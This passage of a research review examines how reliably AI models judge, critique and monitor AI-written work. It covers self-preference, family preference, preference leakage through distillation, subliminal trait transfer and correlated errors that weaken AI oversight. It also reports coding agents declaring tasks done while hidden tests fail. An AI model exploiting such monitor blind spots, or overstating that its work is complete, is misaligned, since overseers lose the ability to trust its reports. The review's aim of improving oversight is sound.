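Larger models tended to keep more of their self-preference, which is a reason not to dismiss it as models improve. But the figure for Qwen2.5-72B rests on only 20 wrong answers, and nearly all the models are several generations old. The control is also imperfect, because two wrong answers can be wrong in different ways and one may be more tempting than the other. Roytburg and colleagues got similar results, with more uncertainty, when they used only substitutes that had made the same mistake as the judge. For open-ended tasks such as summarising, other models decided which answer was better, so some of the "worse" answers may not have been worse.

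The objection weakens some of the medical results but not others. A judge that ranked eight answers at random would place each at 4.5 on average. The two Qwen models' answers ranked near the bottom, at about 6.5 and 7, so random ranking would have raised them by two places or more even without self-preference. Their actual gains of 0.73 and 0.32 places could therefore come from weak judging. Weak judging doesn't explain the result for GPT-5.6 Terra. Its answers averaged 3.4, so random ranking would have lowered them, but Terra raised its own answers by 2.2 places. Terra either has a bias or uses its own criteria for a good medical answer.

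For someone assigning reviews, though, poor judgement is nearly as good a reason as bias to forbid self-review. A model reviewing its own wrong answer is always judging a question it has just got wrong. Llama 3.3 70B voted for its own wrong answers on general knowledge about two-thirds of the time, and those answers would have passed review whether the cause was bias or poor judgement. A different model will have got some of those questions right. Where it also got the question wrong, changing the reviewer achieves little, and the company needs a better judge or a way to check the answer directly.

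### Missing its own mistakes

Coding agents can usually look for their own mistakes by writing and running tests before they finish. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, examined how well this works over a long series of requests. They took 280 sequences of 20 requests each from the histories of 140 real software projects. An agent handled each request in a new conversation, building on the code it had left from earlier requests. Hidden tests recorded what had gone wrong, but nobody told the agent the results.

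The ten agents included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. On average, only 51% of attempts ended with all the hidden tests passing. The agents declared a request done once their own tests passed, but those tests barely lowered the chance that a mistake remained. The agents rarely found the mistake later. Requests that started from broken code failed about twice as often as those that started from working code.

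Cuadron and Gupta also asked five models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5, to review finished implementations without telling them who had written the code. The reviewers were right 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Since they didn't know the author, and the code wasn't in their own part of the conversation, self-attribution bias can't be the main explanation for their low accuracy.

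GPT-5 did much better in the self-attribution experiment, where it separated working patches from broken ones almost perfectly in a new conversation. One likely reason is that the mistakes in BOBA had already gotten past the agent's own tests, which catch the easy errors and leave a later reviewer with mostly the ones that are hard to see. If so, a reviewer's success rate on ordinary bugs is a poor predictor of how well it will review the work of an agent that tests its own code.

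The 53% figure doesn't show whether a different model would do better than the model that wrote the work. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared self-review with review by another model, using Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 running in Codex. Each model wrote solutions to 116 recent programming problems, and each reviewed both sets. The reviewer saw the problem and the draft and had to return a final program without running any code.

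| Author | Reviewer | Correct before review | Correct after review | Failures fixed | Working programs broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Claude | 71.6% | 89.7% | 26 | 5 |
| Codex | Codex | 71.6% | 84.5% | 21 | 6 |
| Claude | Claude | 91.4% | 91.4% | 3 | 3 |
| Claude | Codex | 91.4% | 82.8% | 3 | 13 |

Self-review helped Codex, which fixed 21 of the 33 problems it had first got wrong. Claude fixed 26 of them, though at least one of its fixes only removed formatting marks that had stopped the test program from reading the solution. Claude gained nothing overall from reviewing its own work, perhaps because it had already checked that work more thoroughly, as it took more than twice as long as Codex to write each solution.

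Using a different model as the reviewer made results worse when that model was the weaker one. Codex found three of Claude's ten failures, as many as Claude did, but it also broke 13 working programs. In one case, it replaced a working method for tracking a median with one that failed. Xiang and colleagues point out that they always told the reviewer to produce a final program and never told it to decide first whether the draft needed changing. The study covers one pair of models on short, self-contained problems, and it can't separate the effect of using a different model from the effect of using a better one.

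Song tested which errors different reviewers find in 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6, each with five planted errors. The reviewers were Claude in the original session, Claude in a fresh session, and three models from other developers. Song scored them by F1, which combines the share of planted errors a reviewer finds with the share of its complaints that match a planted error, so a reviewer can't score well by flagging everything.

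A fresh Claude session scored 28.6%, and GPT-5.4, the strongest outside reviewer, scored 32.3%. The difference was not statistically significant, but that does not prove the two are equally good. They may suit different work, since Claude did better on code (40.7% against 37.2%) and GPT-5.4 did much better on documents (42.1% against 24.5%), though Song did not test these differences for significance.

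In the runs that Song compared, Claude and GPT-5.4 caught partly different errors. Claude matched 56 of the 150 errors and GPT-5.4 matched 64, but only 35 were matched by both. Together they covered 85 (56.7%), while two fresh Claude sessions covered significantly fewer, 64 (42.7%). Replacing one of two same-model reviews with a review by a different model therefore looks worthwhile. But the mixed pair did not significantly beat two reviews by GPT-5.4. In that comparison, which left out one piece of work because a session failed, the mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and the two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76. The benefit may come from adding a better reviewer rather than from mixing models.

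This is a small, single-author preprint, and its results need caution. All the reviewed work was in Korean and came from one model. The study used an automatic matcher to link complaints to planted errors, and nobody checked the matches by hand. The matcher compared complaints with Korean text, so it may have undercounted Claude's findings, many of which were in English. Results also varied a lot between runs, with single fresh Claude sessions matching 56, 37 and 29 errors per set. Across runs, the mixed pairs still covered more of the errors (44.7% to 56.7%) than the pairs of Claude sessions (30.0% to 42.7%), but the headline comparison uses some of the best runs.

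Planted errors, like the bugs inserted to test CriticGPT, may also miss the author's blind spots. According to Song's logs, Claude planted the errors in this experiment on instruction, so the experiment may make self-review look better than it is.

### A new session, a hidden name or a different model

Starting a new session is the cheapest remedy. Khullar and colleagues found that presenting the action for review in a new conversation avoids most self-attribution bias. Developers may be reluctant to do this because asking a follow-up question in the same conversation can reuse earlier computation, which saves money. That saving is a poor reason to stay in the same conversation when the monitor decides whether actions may run.

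A new session doesn't remove self-preference, since the judges in the medical study showed it without having seen the conversation that produced the answers. It also doesn't clearly help a model find its mistakes. In Song's experiment, Claude scored 28.6% in a fresh session and 27.1% in the original one, not a significant difference. The fresh session also lacked the original request, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of starting a new session. A second review in the original session scored 21.7%, significantly worse than a review in a fresh session.

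Hiding the author's name does even less to reduce self-preference. When Ansari and colleagues showed judges the names of the models behind 200 sets of answers, self-preference fell slightly, from 1.24 places with the names hidden to 1.15.

Names do affect scores when they identify work as the judge's own. Chae and colleagues paired selections that a judge had scored about equally, one made by the judge and one by another model, then labelled each as "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". Half the labels were false. The "own" label raised scores by 0.43 points on the seven-point scale, regardless of which model had made the selection. Six of the ten judges both raised scores for work labelled as their own and lowered them for work labelled as another's. Claude Opus 4.7 did only the first, and GPT-5.5 did only the second. When the team repeated the test with research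 proposals, the "own" label raised overall scores by about 0.2 points out of ten but lowered the scores for feasibility.

This conflicts less than it seems to with the finding that stating authorship hardly affects ratings of code, because differences of up to half a point on a ten-point scale leave room for an effect of this kind. A label may also have more influence on ratings of stories, whose appeal is a matter of taste, than on ratings of code, which gives a judge something definite to check. Removing phrases such as "your answer" from a review prompt is easy and worth doing for subjective scores, but it can't help a reviewer see an error that it would otherwise miss.

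Using a different model is the only one of these changes that stops the author from scoring its own work. A good enough reviewer can also find errors that the author overlooked, but Gemini 2.5 Flash, the weakest outside reviewer in Song's experiment, scored 24.0%, below Claude in either session. Outside reviewers also raise false alarms because of gaps in their own knowledge, most often by claiming that a feature or tool the author used correctly does not exist. Song attributed 187 of their 1,995 false alarms to such gaps, an approximate count based on a keyword search.

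The case for excluding the author is therefore strongest when the review produces a score or an approval that nobody will check, and weaker when the reviewer only lists possible flaws. The author found many errors on a second look in both code-review experiments, and an outside model can be the second reviewer.

None of these changes will help much when every available model struggles to tell correct work from incorrect work, as the reviewers in BOBA did. An outside check did help there. Cuadron and Gupta told agents when a hidden test had failed, without saying which one, and allowed one repair attempt. Average completion rose from 51% to 59%. Agents fixed between a tenth and a third of their mistakes with this message alone, and between a quarter and a half when told which test had failed. The repairs also raised the share of sequences in which a test passed and later failed by 3 to 9 percentage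 points, so the repaired code needs checking too.

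## How shared training lineage links an author and its evaluator

Giving a review to a different model stops the author from scoring its own work, but the two models may still be linked by *training lineage*, which is what a model inherits from other models. They can share a base model, or a developer can train one on text that the other wrote (synthetic training data) or train it to imitate the other (distillation).

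An evaluator related to the author model can fail in the same two ways as a model reviewing its own work. It may favour the author's output, or it may share the author's mistakes and so miss them. The first problem mainly affects judges, since they produce scores and preferences, but the second affects critics and monitors as much as judges.

### Favouring a relative's output

*Family preference* is the extra support that a judge gives to outputs from its own model family. As with self-preference, a judge may also favor its family's answers because they are better. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) addressed this by having every family judge every other. The four families were Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5, all open-weight. For each of 194 prompts, each judge compared all six pairings of the families' answers in both orders, which makes 194 × 6 × 2 × 4 =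 9,312 judgments. No judge scored its own text. When a judge picked different winners in the two orders, each answer got half a point.

Comparing a judge's support for its own family's answers with its support for other families' answers does not isolate bias, because other judges may prefer the same answers. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 62.0% support and the other families' answers 46.0% on average, a gap of 16 points. The Yi judge gave Yi's answers 49.7% and the others 50.1%. Qwen looks heavily biased and Yi looks fair by this comparison, but the other judges also supported Qwen's answers most and Yi's least.

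Awuni and colleagues instead compared how different judges rated the same family's answers. The three unrelated judges gave Qwen's answers 54.4% support and Yi's answers 42.1%. In both cases, the judge from the same family as the answers gave them 7.6 points more support than the unrelated judges did.

| Family | Support from its own judge | Support from the other three judges | Gap when comparing one judge's scores | Gap when comparing judges |
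|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | +16 points | +7.6 points |
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | +6 points | +3.4 points |
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | +6 points | +8.4 points |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | 0 points | +7.6 points |

A little algebra shows why the two methods disagree. Write the support that judge *j* gives to family *c* as

*P*(*j*, *c*) = 0.5 + *b*<sub>c</sub> + *γ*<sub>jc</sub>,

where *b*<sub>c</sub> is how strong the family's answers are and *γ*<sub>jc</sub> is the extra support that this judge gives to this family. The strengths add up to zero across families, and the extras add up to zero across each judge's scores and across each family's judges. With four families, the other three values therefore average minus a third of the remaining one. For a family *f*, this gives

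- its judge's support for *f*, minus the same judge's support for the other families: (4/3)(*b*<sub>f</sub> + *γ*<sub>ff</sub>)
- its judge's support for *f*, minus the other judges' support for *f*: (4/3)*γ*<sub>ff</sub>

Comparing different judges' scores on the same answers, as in the medical study of self-preference, removes the family's strength *b*<sub>f</sub>, which would remain in a comparison of one judge's scores.

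Across the four families, the average lift was 6.7 points (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 8.4). It did not shrink when Awuni and colleagues added human annotators' verdicts as a separate measure of quality, although the two annotators agreed on only two-thirds of the items. When the experiment was repeated with smaller judges and about a third of the prompts, the average was nearly the same, but the lifts for Qwen and Llama were no longer clearly above zero.

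Familiarity may explain much of the judge's preference for answers from related models. On average, the judge assigned about twice as much probability to each token of a related model's answer as to each token of an unrelated model's answer. Controlling for token probability reduced the family effect by 61%. This doesn't prove that familiarity causes the preference, because something else could make a related model's text both more predictable and more appealing.

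The judges also picked a different winner in 55.4% of cases when the order of the answers changed. Those cases count as ties, so the average doesn't reflect any family preference in them. Among the consistent verdicts the lift was 21.1 points, but these are a selected group, with many more from Qwen than from Gemma, so the true effect may be smaller. Having one judge related to one of the authors changed 18.5% of outcomes compared with a panel balanced across the families. The models are old, though, and the prompts were open-ended questions in English, with no separate test on code or maths.

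Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used people as the yardstick instead of other judges. Nine models answered 596 prompts and scored all 5,364 answers, and three people rated each answer on the same qualities, such as completeness and helpfulness. Leaving out some constants, they modelled each score as

judge's score = strictness + *β* × human score + *s* (if the judge wrote the answer) + *f* (if a relative wrote it).

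The strictness term accounts for some judges being harsher than others, and *β* measures how closely a judge follows the human ratings. Family preference, *f*, is the amount a judge adds to its score for an answer from its own model family, beyond what the human rating would predict. It was positive for the Claude and GPT judges, but the Llama and Mistral judges showed no family preference. The biases were small in absolute terms, but they could still change a ranking because most average scores fell between 0.90 and 1.0.

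The two studies reach different results for Llama. The difference may be one of degree, since Llama's lift was the smallest of the four in the experiment that compared pairs of answers, or it may come from different Llama versions. Using human judgments as the baseline also has a weakness, because if people and a judge prefer different styles, the regression may count that difference as bias. Family preference is common but not universal, and a company can check its own judges by having several unrelated ones score the same sample of outputs.

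### Preference that passes through training data

A model's family doesn't show whose text it was trained on. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested how a judge scores a model trained on the judge's own writing. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The team then trained separate copies of two base models, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B, on each set of answers, so students with the same base model differed only in their teacher. The three teachers then judged the students against each other.

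Let *W*(*i*, *j*) be the share of comparisons that the student of model *i* wins when model *j* is the judge, and let *A*(*i*) be the average of that student's win rates under the two judges. The preference leakage score for a pair is

½ × [(*W*(*i*, *i*) − *A*(*i*)) / *A*(*i*) + (*W*(*j*, *j*) − *A*(*j*)) / *A*(*j*)].

Suppose GPT-4o's student beats Gemini's student 60% of the time when GPT-4o judges and 40% of the time when Gemini judges. Its average win rate across the two judges is 50%, and its win rate under its own teacher is 20% higher than that average. The same is true of Gemini's student, so the score is 20%. As in the family experiment, the score compares different judges' results for the same student, so a student's quality alone doesn't produce a high score.

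Li and colleagues then replaced the judges with less closely related ones. The last column below converts each score into win rates for two evenly matched students.

| Relationship between the judge and the model that wrote the training data | Leakage score | Student's win rate under the related judge / the other judge |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% | 62% / 38% |
| Writer had itself trained on the judge's outputs | 19.3% or 22.3%, depending on the prompts | 60% / 40% or 61% / 39% |
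| Same series (such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo) | 8.9% | 54% / 46% |
| Same family, different series (such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 2.8% | 51% / 49% |

The second row is a concern for anyone who relies on developers' names to establish independence. In this case, a Mistral model learned from the judge's answers and then wrote the training data for a new Mistral student. Although the judge came from another developer and was two steps removed from the student, the score was nearly as high as for direct training and more than twice as high as for a model in the judge's own series.

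These figures all come from one pair of students, taught by GPT-4o and Gemini. Other pairs gave quite different results. When the teachers were GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, the scores were close to zero for both base models. Neither judge may have favoured its student, or GPT-4o and Llama could rate the same kinds of output highly. In that case, each would favour both students, and a measure based on the difference between them would miss the bias. The drop to 2.8% is also hard to interpret, because the judges from a different series were older and weaker, and random errors would lower the score.

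Leakage depended heavily on how the student learned. It was 23.6% when the student trained directly on the teacher's answers and 5.2% when the teacher was used only to choose between pairs of answers. Showing the student a few examples, without training it, produced no leakage. When the team mixed the teacher's answers with text from other sources, leakage rose with the teacher's share, and no share was clearly safe. Leakage was lowest for questions with definite answers, such as maths, and higher for writing and programming.

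The judges could not reliably recognise their own students' answers, so asking a judge whether it is related to the author won't help. A small classifier trained to tell three students apart identified the right one 82.4% of the time. Style and formatting seem to carry some of the signal. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style, leakage between GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%, but it fell much less between Llama and Gemini.

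The evaluator can also be a model that was trained on the author's outputs. In *LLM See, LLM Do*, Shimabucoro, Ruder and colleagues (2024) trained models on each other's answers to 52,000 everyday instructions and then used them as judges. After training on Mixtral's answers, a Llama 2 model chose answers by Mixtral-based models 2.3 points more often than before. After training on answers from the much smaller Llama 2, Mixtral chose answers by Llama-based models 4.4 points more often and agreed with human judges almost 10 points less often. An exclusion rule for distillation should therefore apply whether the evaluator was the teacher or the student.

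### Traits that pass through unrelated text

Research on *subliminal learning* suggests that a teacher model can influence a student trained on its text even after a developer filters that text. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarises the basic experiment. A teacher told to love cats writes unrelated text, such as a continuation of a number sequence. A student trained on those numbers sometimes starts to express a love of cats too, although the data never mentions them. Cloud and colleagues, who discovered the effect, found it reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models. Their results suggested that it might require the teacher and student to start from the same weights (the values that training adjusts).

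Later experiments show that shared starting weights make the transfer much stronger in some models but are not necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, varied what the teacher and student had in common, using small models whose training is fully documented. For each student, they measured the probability of naming the teacher's favourite animal and compared it with control students that had learned from an unbiased teacher. With Pythia models of 160 million parameters, the results were:

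- **Same model.** The student's probability was higher than that of every control in 97% of runs. In those runs, the median rise was 35.3 percentage points.
- **Same starting weights, but training data in a different order.** This happened in 47% of runs, with a median rise of 6.0 points.
- **Different starting weights and a different data order.** This happened in 19% of runs, with a median rise of 0.8 points.

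Transfer even occurred between two unrelated families, Pythia and OLMo, in 14% of runs, with a median rise of 2.5 points. Among the OLMo models, sharing starting weights but not training data gave no advantage over sharing neither. Tang and colleagues also found that the effect can be much stronger in one direction than in the other.

Larger models show a similar gap. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen model with a preference for cats generated a million number sequences. After training on them, a second copy of that Qwen model answered "cat" 57% to 80% of the time. A Llama model trained on the same sequences gave that answer only a few percent of the time, up from zero before training. Each setting had only one run at that scale, but smaller experiments with two runs showed the same pattern.

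The trait can also be a skill. *Beyond Owls* (2026) used a Qwen model that was good at counting letters to write answers to unrelated instructions. Training an ordinary copy of the same model on these answers raised its letter-counting accuracy from about 27% to as much as 59.8%. A Nemotron model, from another developer, stayed at about 9.5% after the same training, though it could learn the task when trained on it directly.

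One explanation is that each model represents a trait differently. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) treats a trait as a direction in the model's internal activity. For ten traits, the direction taken from one model helped predict that model's text more reliably than another model's. A student whose internals differ from its teacher's therefore has less to pick up. Several studies that Tang and colleagues cite suggest that ordinary prose carries traits across model families more easily than numbers do, perhaps because prose can convey meaning as well as statistical quirks.

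The main concern when assigning reviews is a student model that starts from the same base model as its teacher. Filtering the teacher's text does not make that student independent. The evidence is much weaker for models with different bases. None of these experiments tested reviewing; they measured traits such as a model's favourite animal, and did not show that leniency or a blind spot for a certain kind of bug passes from teacher to student in the same way.

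### Sharing a relative's mistakes

Even a perfectly fair evaluator is of little use if it makes the same mistakes as the author. *Correlated errors* are mistakes that two models make on the same items more often than they would by chance. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured them by *agreement when both err*, which is how often two models choose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions they both get wrong. With four options, three are wrong, so two models that pick wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time.

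On HELM, a Stanford leaderboard, pairs drawn from 71 models gave the same answer about 60% of the time when both were wrong. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, where most questions have ten options, the figure was 42.3%, compared with 12.7% by chance. Shared training may not explain all of this agreement, because some wrong answers are tempting enough that unrelated models choose them too. The cause makes little difference to someone assigning reviews, because the reviewer misses the mistake either way.

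Kim and colleagues then estimated which features of a pair of models were associated with higher agreement. On Hugging Face, sharing a company added 6.6 percentage points and sharing a base architecture added 7.6. On HELM, sharing a company added only 2.2 points, while two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13.5 points more often than two average models. The same difference in accuracy added about 5 points on Hugging Face. A ban on same-company review would therefore remove some of the overlap, but two strong models from rival companies may still agree more often than two average models from the same company.

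The rate at which two models agree when both are wrong doesn't measure how often both are wrong. Suppose an author and an evaluator each answer 100 four-option questions and each get 20 wrong. If both are wrong on 10 questions and choose the same wrong answer on 6 of them, their agreement when both are wrong is 60%. It is also 60% if both are wrong on only 5 questions and agree on 3. But if the evaluator checks the author's answers by solving the questions itself, it approves 6 of the author's 20 mistakes in the first case and 3 in the second. If their errors were unrelated, it would approve between 1 and 2 on average.

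*CAPA*, or chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement, takes both things into account. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, define it as

*κ*<sub>p</sub> = (*c*<sub>obs</sub> − *c*<sub>exp</sub>) / (1 − *c*<sub>exp</sub>).

Here *c*<sub>obs</sub> is the observed agreement. For each question, multiply the probabilities that the two models give to each option, add up the products, and then average over all questions. The agreement expected from two unrelated models of the same accuracy is

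*c*<sub>exp</sub> = *p̄*<sub>1</sub>*p̄*<sub>2</sub> + (1 − *p̄*<sub>1</sub>)(1 − *p̄*<sub>2</sub>) × average of 1/(number of options − 1),

where *p̄*<sub>1</sub> and *p̄*<sub>2</sub> are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct answer. The formula assumes that an unrelated model spreads its mistakes evenly over the wrong options. If a provider doesn't reveal probabilities, the chosen answer can count as 1 and the rest as 0.

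In the example, both models are right on 70 questions and give the same wrong answer on 6, so *c*<sub>obs</sub> is 0.76. The expected agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 × 1/3, or about 0.653. CAPA is therefore (0.76 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.31. A score of 0 would mean the models agree no more often than unrelated models of the same accuracy, and 1 would mean they always agree.

Goel and colleagues used CAPA to test whether judges favour models that resemble them. Nine judges marked free-text answers from 39 models to 8,707 difficult questions as right or wrong, without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to more similar models, even after the team controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet the Llama model was more accurate than Qwen2.5-7B on a multiple-choice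 version of the questions (51% against 41%).

Goel and colleagues call this "affinity bias", but it can arise without favouritism, because a judge with no answer key will approve a wrong answer that it believes itself. Kim and colleagues simulated this by treating one model's answers as the key and marking other models against it. This inflated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company as the judge, because shared mistakes counted as correct. Stronger models lost marks where they were right and the judge was wrong. To distinguish favouritism from shared mistakes, an evaluator needs questions with known answers, to check whether the judge would have made the same mistake itself.

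Goel and colleagues also grouped 130 models by accuracy and compared only pairs from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions explained little of this, and the trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. Together with the HELM result, this is the best evidence that choosing models from different companies is not enough to make their errors independent. Both studies are correlational, rely on multiple-choice tests, and predate the models now in use, so they don't show how often two current models overlook the same bug.

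### Finding lineage that nobody disclosed

Most of what a company knows about a model's lineage comes from the developer's documentation, which often omits the training data and so may not reveal that two models are related. Kim and colleagues found that Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, which made up about 22% of the test. The team knew of no public statement linking the two models. Such close agreement is a good reason not to have one model evaluate the other, though it doesn't establish how they are related.

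Several tests check directly whether two models are related. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) tests whether one model is a fine-tuned version of another by sending both the same prompts and comparing their outputs. It reports 90–95% precision and 80–90% recall, so 5 to 10 of every 100 pairs flagged are false alarms, and 10 to 20 of every 100 true parent–child pairs are missed. These figures apply to lightly customised open-source models and don't cover a model that started from a different base and was trained on the other model's text.

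*Stemma* (2026) covers a wider range of derived models and needs only text responses from the suspect model. But the tester must have the other model's logits, the raw scores behind its choice of each token. A developer can run this test on its own models, and anyone can run it on open-weight models, but a customer comparing two closed models usually can't. The method also assumes that the suspect model's provider isn't filtering or altering responses to defeat the test. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) instead looks for traces of memorised training data, either in the suspect model's responses or in text it may have produced, and doesn't require access to that model's weights.

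A positive result from any of these tests is worth acting on when other evaluators are available. A negative result is weaker evidence, because preference leakage can arise when only a modest share of the training data is synthetic, which tests for fine-tuned copies aren't designed to detect. When the concern is shared mistakes, measuring them directly is more useful than reconstructing the models' history.

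### Exclusion rules, from loose to strict

The evidence supports five exclusion rules, each of which removes more evaluators than the one before. To see what they cost, return to the company with five coding models. Suppose A1 and A2 belong to the same series. B1 and B2 come from one developer but from different series. C, from a third developer, trained partly on A1's outputs. Finally, the company's tests show that B1 and C make unusually similar mistakes. If the company adds the rules one at a time, and applies each in both directions, the number of eligible evaluators falls as follows:

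| Rule added | What the company must know | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | Which model wrote each output | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Same series | The model's series or base | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Same developer | Who made the model | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Known distillation | Whose text it trained on | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Similarity above a threshold | Both models' mistakes on the same items | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

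With all five rules, every model still has the two evaluators the company wants, but A1, B1 and C have no spare. If only A1, B1 and C are good enough to review, C has no eligible evaluator, because its links to A1 and B1 rule out both. A company can count the eligible evaluators for each author before it adopts a rule.

The table ranks the rules by how many evaluators each removes, not by how much harm each prevents. Banning self-review has the strongest support. Banning review within a series comes next, given the lift of 6.7 points and the leakage score of 8.9%. The evidence for extending the ban to a developer's other series is weaker, since leakage there was only 2.8% and the added overlap in mistakes ranged from 2.2 to 6.6 points. Known distillation produced scores of around 20%, so a company that can adopt only one of these two extensions should probably start by barring review between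 models linked by distillation, even though the evidence comes from a single experiment. The same-developer rule is still useful when the company knows nothing about how the models were trained, because the developer's name is public.

A similarity threshold is the most direct rule against shared mistakes, but also the easiest to misuse. Goel and colleagues found that judges gave steadily higher scores to models more similar to themselves, so there is no natural cutoff. Strong models also tend to resemble each other, so a strict threshold could remove the best evaluators and keep the worst. A model that guesses at random has a CAPA of 0, the same as an expert whose mistakes are unrelated to the author's. The company should first set a minimum standard for finding errors, then use similarity only to choose among the evaluators that meet it. If it has a set of the author's known mistakes, it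 can instead test each evaluator on those.

As with self-review, the rules can be looser for a critic that only lists possible bugs than for a judge whose verdict is final. A strong model from the same series as the author may be worth keeping as an additional critic, but not as the only one.

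## How many evaluators each output needs

Exclusion rules determine which evaluators may review an output, but not how many should. Each extra review uses tokens and leaves less capacity for other outputs, so it is worth adding only if it provides information the earlier reviews lacked. That depends largely on whether the evaluators make different mistakes.

### The jury theorem and its weak point

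The classic argument for using more evaluators is Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785. Suppose three judges each decide whether an output is acceptable, each is right 70% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. The majority is right if all three are right (0.7³, or 34.3%) or if exactly two are (3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or 44.1%), which adds up to 78.4%. The majority's accuracy rises to 83.7% with five such judges and about 90% with nine, and it approaches 100% as more are added.

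Condorcet's jury theorem assumes that each judge does better than chance. If each is right only 40% of the time, a majority of three is right 35.2% of the time, and adding more judges lowers accuracy further. The theorem also assumes that judges err independently, which AI judges rarely do, partly because they share training and partly because some outputs are hard for every judge.

A common measure of the overlap is the correlation between two judges' error records, where each item is 1 if the judge got it wrong and 0 if it got it right. If two judges are each wrong 30% of the time and this correlation is 0.4, both are wrong on 17.4% of items. If their errors were uncorrelated, both would be wrong on 9%.

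The *effective number of votes* turns the correlation into a panel size:

*n*<sub>eff</sub> = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*),

where *k* is the number of evaluators and *ρ* is the average error correlation across all pairs of them. The formula comes from survey sampling. If a single vote has variance *σ*², the average of *k* independent votes has variance *σ*²/*k*, while the average of *k* correlated votes has variance *σ*²(1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)/*k*. The effective number is the count of independent votes that would give the same variance. It equals *k* when *ρ* is 0 and 1 when *ρ* is 1. As the panel grows it approaches 1/*ρ*, so at a correlation of 0.4 no number of judges is worth more than two and a half.

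The formula describes how much averaging reduces noise. It doesn't give the panel's accuracy, which also depends on how good the judges are and how much they differ in quality.

### Nine judges worth two

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula to nine judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, from seven model families. In the main test, the judges read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it, or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and their most common label counted as correct. The average error correlation was 0.391, which gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 effective votes.

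The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%. Kohli also simulated nine judges with the same individual error rates, matched for label and difficulty, who voted independently. Their majority would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine real judges were wrong on 51 of the pairs, where independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. Three further tests gave similar results:

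| Task | Effective votes | Panel majority | Best single judge | Majority if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Choosing the likelier of two hypotheses (AlphaNLI) | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Choosing the better of two answers (RewardBench) | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

A company needs labelled examples to find out which judge is best before it can keep that one and drop the rest. The best judge also varied by dataset, with Qwen3-32B first on MNLI and Claude Sonnet 4.5 first on SNLI and RewardBench.

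More complex ways of combining the votes helped little. The Dawid–Skene method estimates each judge's error rates from patterns of agreement, without knowing the correct answers. It scored 70.7% on MNLI, below the simple majority. Weighting each judge by its measured accuracy scored 72.2%. Across the four tasks, these two methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the majority vote's actual accuracy and the accuracy it would have if the judges' errors were independent. Giving less weight to judges with highly correlated errors closed about 21% of that gap on RewardBench but did worse than a simple majority on AlphaNLI.

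Adding judges to the panel also helped little. On MNLI, the average panel of two judges was worth 1.45 independent votes, three were worth 1.69, five 1.96, and all nine 2.18. Six of the nine judges lowered the panel's accuracy. Lowering the correlation between judges would help far more. If it were 0.20 instead of 0.39, the same nine judges would be worth about 3.5 independent votes.

Picking judges from different families did little to lower the correlation between them in Kohli's study. The two same-family pairs had correlations of about 0.44, compared with an average of 0.39 for pairs from different families. The three most correlated pairs were all from different families, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro highest at 0.60. When Kohli kept only the most accurate judge from each family, the remaining seven were worth 1.93 votes, less than the full panel of nine was worth. This fits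 the finding by Kim and colleagues, and by Goel and colleagues, that accurate models from rival developers tend to make the same mistakes.

It is uncertain how far this carries over to reviews of code or agents' actions. All four tasks ask for one of two or three labels, so two judges who are both wrong often have to give the same wrong answer. A critic reading a long program can miss one bug and find another, which is why Claude and GPT-5.4 together covered more planted errors in Song's experiment than either did alone. The three tests with human labels also include many ambiguous items, on which an "error" may just mean siding with the minority of people. Ambiguity can't fully explain the low effective numbers, since RewardBench has fixed answers and gave the lowest of the four. On the 179 MNLI pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 votes.

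A company can measure the correlation on its own work by having every candidate evaluator review the same sample of outputs, whose faults the company already knows. Kohli's estimate stabilized after 200 to 300 items.

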